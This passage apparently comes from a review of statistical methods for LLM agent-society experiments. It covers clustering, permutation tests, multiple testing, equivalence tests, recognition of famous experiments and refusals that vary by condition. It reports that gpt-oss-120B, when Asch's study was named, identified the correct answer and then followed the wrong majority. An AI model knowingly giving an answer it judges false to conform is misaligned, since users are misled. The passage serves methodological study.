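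The correlation may be much lower than 0.5 in practice. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran groups of eight copies of one model. In the main condition, the copies discussed a budget in pairs for 30 rounds and took a short personality questionnaire before and after. The correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At 0.129, eight agents count as about four independent ones.

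Zheng and colleagues conclude that conversation makes agents dependent on one another. Their main evidence is that questionnaire answers changed more after conversation than without it, but the average could shift this way even if the agents remained independent. The correlations are more direct evidence, but they are small and come from at most eight runs per condition.

Taking one average per society avoids having to estimate r. It also wastes little data, because each average still uses every agent.

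Questions can form clusters too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of a model's score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the 100 problems in a set built from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems.

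A correction calculated from the same data can fail when there are few clusters. Qiu also computed 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, but with ten templates these intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

### Society, prompt or model

The society is the right unit of analysis when agents interact and the experimenter assigns whole societies to conditions. When agents answer separately, the right unit is usually the prompt. Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgements on only 194 prompts, so they calculated uncertainty over prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. Counting every answer separately in one of its measurements would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

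Testing more models on the same prompts does not increase the number of independent prompts. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), three models reviewed the same code changes. Pooling their pilot results gave p = 0.044 for the effect under study. The p-value rose to 0.19 when the analysis grouped results by code change, and to 0.25 when it grouped them by project.

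To support a claim about language models in general, a study has to count each model as one observation, however many answers it collects from that model. Chen therefore reduced each model to a single effect and tested the 15 OpenAI effects together. Even 15 may overstate the number of independent observations, because models from one developer are likely to resemble one another. Small panels are also a problem because, according to *GYROval* (2026), tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models.

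The best remedy is often to vary the condition within each cluster, for example by showing every question under both an in-group and an out-group label. The experimenter can then calculate one difference between the labels for each question and analyse those differences.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how often a result as large as the observed one would appear if the conditions made no difference. The experimenter reassigns the condition labels in every possible way, or in many random ways, and recalculates the result each time.

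In one of their two scenarios, Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with conversation to five without. Answers changed more in every run with conversation than in any run without it. Thirteen runs can be divided into groups of eight and five in 1,287 ways, and no other division gave as large a gap between the groups. The p-value is therefore 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs between two conditions. Two of these divisions are equally extreme, one in each direction, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10 however large the effect. Four runs per condition lower this limit to 0.03, and five lower it to 0.008.

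In a permutation test, the experimenter must shuffle whole societies between conditions, because shuffling individual agents would wrongly treat them as independent. When each question appears under both labels, the experimenter instead swaps the two labels within each question. If six questions all show a difference in the same direction, only 2 of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the labels give an average difference at least as large as the observed one, so the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03.

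Different shuffles also test different hypotheses. Awuni and colleagues' main test shuffled within prompts and gave p = 0.0002, the smallest value possible with 5,000 random shuffles. A second test shuffled the family labels and gave p = 0.038. Four names can be matched to four judges in only 24 ways, so if this test reassigned the names among the judges, even the most extreme match would have a p-value of about 1/24, or 0.042. Much stronger evidence would then have required more families rather than more prompts.

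### Many tests and claims of no effect

Chen ran 1,115 tests on individual models. If none of the effects were real, about 56 would still be significant at the 5% level. Chen used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant.

Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The procedure sorts them and compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, which are 1/5, 2/5 and so on of the 5% level. The third p-value is the last one below its threshold, so the first three tests count as significant, compared with four without the correction.

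The correction works only if it includes every test the experimenter tried. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends listing the tests in advance, because experimenters can easily try another prompt, model setting or way of interpreting the answers. Experimenters can also hold back some of the data to check the result. Awuni and colleagues set aside a third of their prompts before the analysis. The average family effect in those prompts was 0.062, close to the 0.067 in the full set.

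A small experiment can miss a large effect, so a large p-value does not show that an effect is absent. In an equivalence test, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. The data do so if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds.

Chen set the bounds at one point out of ten. Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of 0.2 points with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.8, and another estimates 0.2 with an interval from −1.3 to 1.7. Neither estimate is significantly different from zero, but only the first experiment supports a claim of no meaningful effect, because its whole interval falls within the bounds.

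This distinction affects how to read some of Chen's results. After one member cheated, favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than a point on 14 of 15 models, but the change passed the equivalence test on only eight. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect in the costless task was also below one point, at 0.42. With eight societies, however, the published 95% interval implies a 90% interval of about −0.6 to 1.4, so an effect of more than one point remains possible.

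### Recognising the experiment

More data cannot fix an experiment in which the model responds to something other than the cue under study. Descriptions of Asch's and Tajfel's experiments are common in training text, so a model may reproduce the published results because it has learned what participants are supposed to do.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports a version of Asch's task in which some prompts named the experiment and others called it a routine group task. gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt didn't name the experiment, but when it did, the model followed the majority in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with invented symbols. In some of these answers, it identified the correct line and then wrote that it would follow the group. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either kind of prompt.

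Naming Asch's study in the prompt may have worked as an instruction to act like one of his participants. The textbook task produced no conformity without the name, so the experiment doesn't show that models recognise a famous study on their own and act it out. A useful test would be to give the same task the name of a study that isn't about conformity. If the model was following the name, it would stop conforming.

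Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the problem for a game in which pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same letter. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had found that whole populations of agents settle on one letter, and described this as a spontaneous social convention. Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game, and identified repeating the same letter as the best move after a match. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be repeating published findings, and that their behaviour alone can't rule this out.

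In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that models shown these rules assume there are only two players. If every pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. Small groups of agents that always chose another letter could also overturn an established convention, which a model following the textbook strategy would have kept.

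The reply is convincing about the population results, but it is a weaker defence of experiments on group bias. No publication says which letter should win, whereas every account of Tajfel's experiment says that people favour their own group. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with equivalent options partly for this reason. When they informally tested a better-known bargaining game, most models' responses attributed their choices to the existing literature.

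*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou et al., 2025), the broadest critique, audits 576 studies of model societies from 350 papers. In the September 2026 version, 91.1% of the studies break at least one of six principles. Five of the principles require agents to differ from one another, interact, remember, receive no instructions that produce the expected result, and remain unaware of the study's purpose. The sixth requires researchers to compare the results with real human data.

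Six recent models correctly identified a study's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. The purpose was easier than average to identify in studies of conformity and peer influence, where at least half of the models identified it in 84% of studies. However, a model's ability to identify the purpose when asked does not show that it used this knowledge when it took part.

Rerunning an experiment with a changed setup provides stronger evidence. In one study of how fake news spreads, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and removing that instruction reduced the share of believers from 56% to 33%. In a conformity study, Zhou and colleagues replaced a count of other agents' answers with a group discussion, and the odds of an agent changing its answer fell by about a third. The discussion changed how the agent learned its peers' opinions as well as how recognisable the experiment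 was, so recognition may not explain the drop.

The 91.1% figure is a less serious problem for experiments on agents than it appears. Scripted peers break the interaction rule, but they let an experimenter hold the messages fixed. Zhou and colleagues say that their principles apply to studies that use models to learn about people, not to studies of how groups of models behave. Whether a model recognizes the experiment still matters to a developer who wants to know how agents will behave at work, where nothing resembles a famous experiment.

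Chen presents the scripted histories, in which models copied even favouritism towards the other group, as an answer to both critiques. They answer the critiques well for the effect of history, but they don't address the label effect in the costless task, which is the part closest to Tajfel's original.

### Unequal refusals

A model may also refuse to take part more often in one condition than in another. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports how often gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between members of two groups, with 160 trials per condition. The prompt described the agreeable and disagreeable personas in one sentence each.

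| Groups | Experiment named | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Set by coin flip | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Set by coin flip | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

When the prompt named the experiment and used the original painters' groups, the model refused between 1.9% and 23.8% of trials, depending on the persona. This means the remaining trials are not comparable across personas. If the model refuses mainly when it would have favoured its own group, the persona with the most refusals will look the fairest.

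A worst-case calculation shows how much refusals could affect the average. Suppose favouritism runs from −1 (everything to the out-group) to 1 (everything to the in-group), and the answers average 0.22 in each of two conditions. With 1.9% refusals, the average over all trials must lie between 0.20 and 0.23, whatever the model would have done in the refused trials. With 23.8% refusals, it could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.41, and repeating the experiment would not narrow this range.

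The analysis program first counted the refusals as unreadable answers because they contained curly apostrophes and the program searched for straight ones. Experimenters should read a sample of discarded answers and report the number of refusals in every condition.

### One wording

Wording can change the size of an effect, as it did in Chen's allocation tasks. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that small changes to a prisoner's dilemma prompt shifted one model's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by only one point, so testing a prompt's wording on one model does not show how much it affects results on others.

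Suppose an effect varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. An experiment that uses one wording then estimates the average effect across wordings with a standard error of at least 10 points, even with a million trials. That minimum falls to 5 points with four wordings and 2.5 with 16. Wordings are therefore another kind of cluster, and a study with one wording has only one such cluster.

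### An experiment that combines the controls

To show how these pieces fit together, suppose each item is a factual question with two options. A partner writes a short argument for the wrong option, and the actor reads it and answers. The outcome is how often the actor chooses the partner's option. The experiment crosses five actor families, five partner families, the four label conditions (no label, true names, shuffled names and colours), both orders of the options and 50 items:

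5 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 50 = 10,000 trials

Varying whether an expert label is present and whether the advice is correct increases the number of trials from 10,000 to 40,000. Each actor should also answer every question alone in both orders, which takes another 500 calls and shows which errors it would have made without advice.

Within every pairing of actor and partner, the shuffled names should match on 10 of the 50 items and the colours on 25, so that matching labels are equally common whether or not the two really belong to the same family. Each name should appear equally often as actor and as partner so that the effect of its reputation cancels out. The items with matching labels should differ between pairings.

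| Question | Comparison | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Do actors favour their own family's writing? | Own-family interaction without labels | 2,500 |
| Do true names add to this? | Own-family interaction with true names, minus the same without labels | 5,000 |
| Does a shared family name matter, whoever wrote the argument? | Matching minus different shuffled names | 2,500 |
| Does an empty group label matter? | Matching minus different colours | 2,500 |
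| Is the colour effect favour or exclusion? | Matching and different colours, each compared with no label | 5,000 |
| Do actors defer to experts? | Expert label minus no expert label | 40,000 |
| Does deferring make actors more accurate? | Effect of the expert label on accuracy, separately for right and wrong advice | 40,000 |
| Do actors defer more to experts from their own family? | Own-family interaction with the expert label, minus the same without it | 40,000 |

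The numbers in the last column overstate the evidence because all the trials use the same 50 questions. Suppose actors adopt the wrong option 30% of the time, and their answers to the same question in the two orders have a correlation of 0.6. If the trials are otherwise independent, the gap without labels between own-family and other pairings has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of about 8 points, which is larger than the 6.7 points that Awuni and colleagues found among judges. The standard error for a single family is about twice as large. To show that any average gap is smaller than 5 points, the experiment would need about 145 questions.

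The easiest way to reduce the number of trials is to show each item in only one order, with half of the items in each order. The basic experiment then needs 5,000 trials. Adding 50 new items brings the total back to 10,000 and reduces the standard error by about a fifth. Using five wordings, each for a fifth of the items, requires no extra trials.

Adding the expert label and correct advice only to the condition without family labels, instead of to all four label conditions, reduces the total from 40,000 trials to 17,500. This still shows whether actors defer to experts and whether deferring helps them, but not whether they defer more when they read that the expert belongs to their own family. Adding the expert label and correct advice to the true-name condition as well would test this and bring the total to 25,000 trials.

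Reducing the grid to three families would cut the basic experiment to 3,600 trials and still allow a separate estimate for each family. But three names can be matched to three families in only six ways, so a test that shuffles the families could not give a p-value below 1/6. Dropping the mixed pairings would remove even more trials, but the experiment could no longer isolate the effect of kinship.
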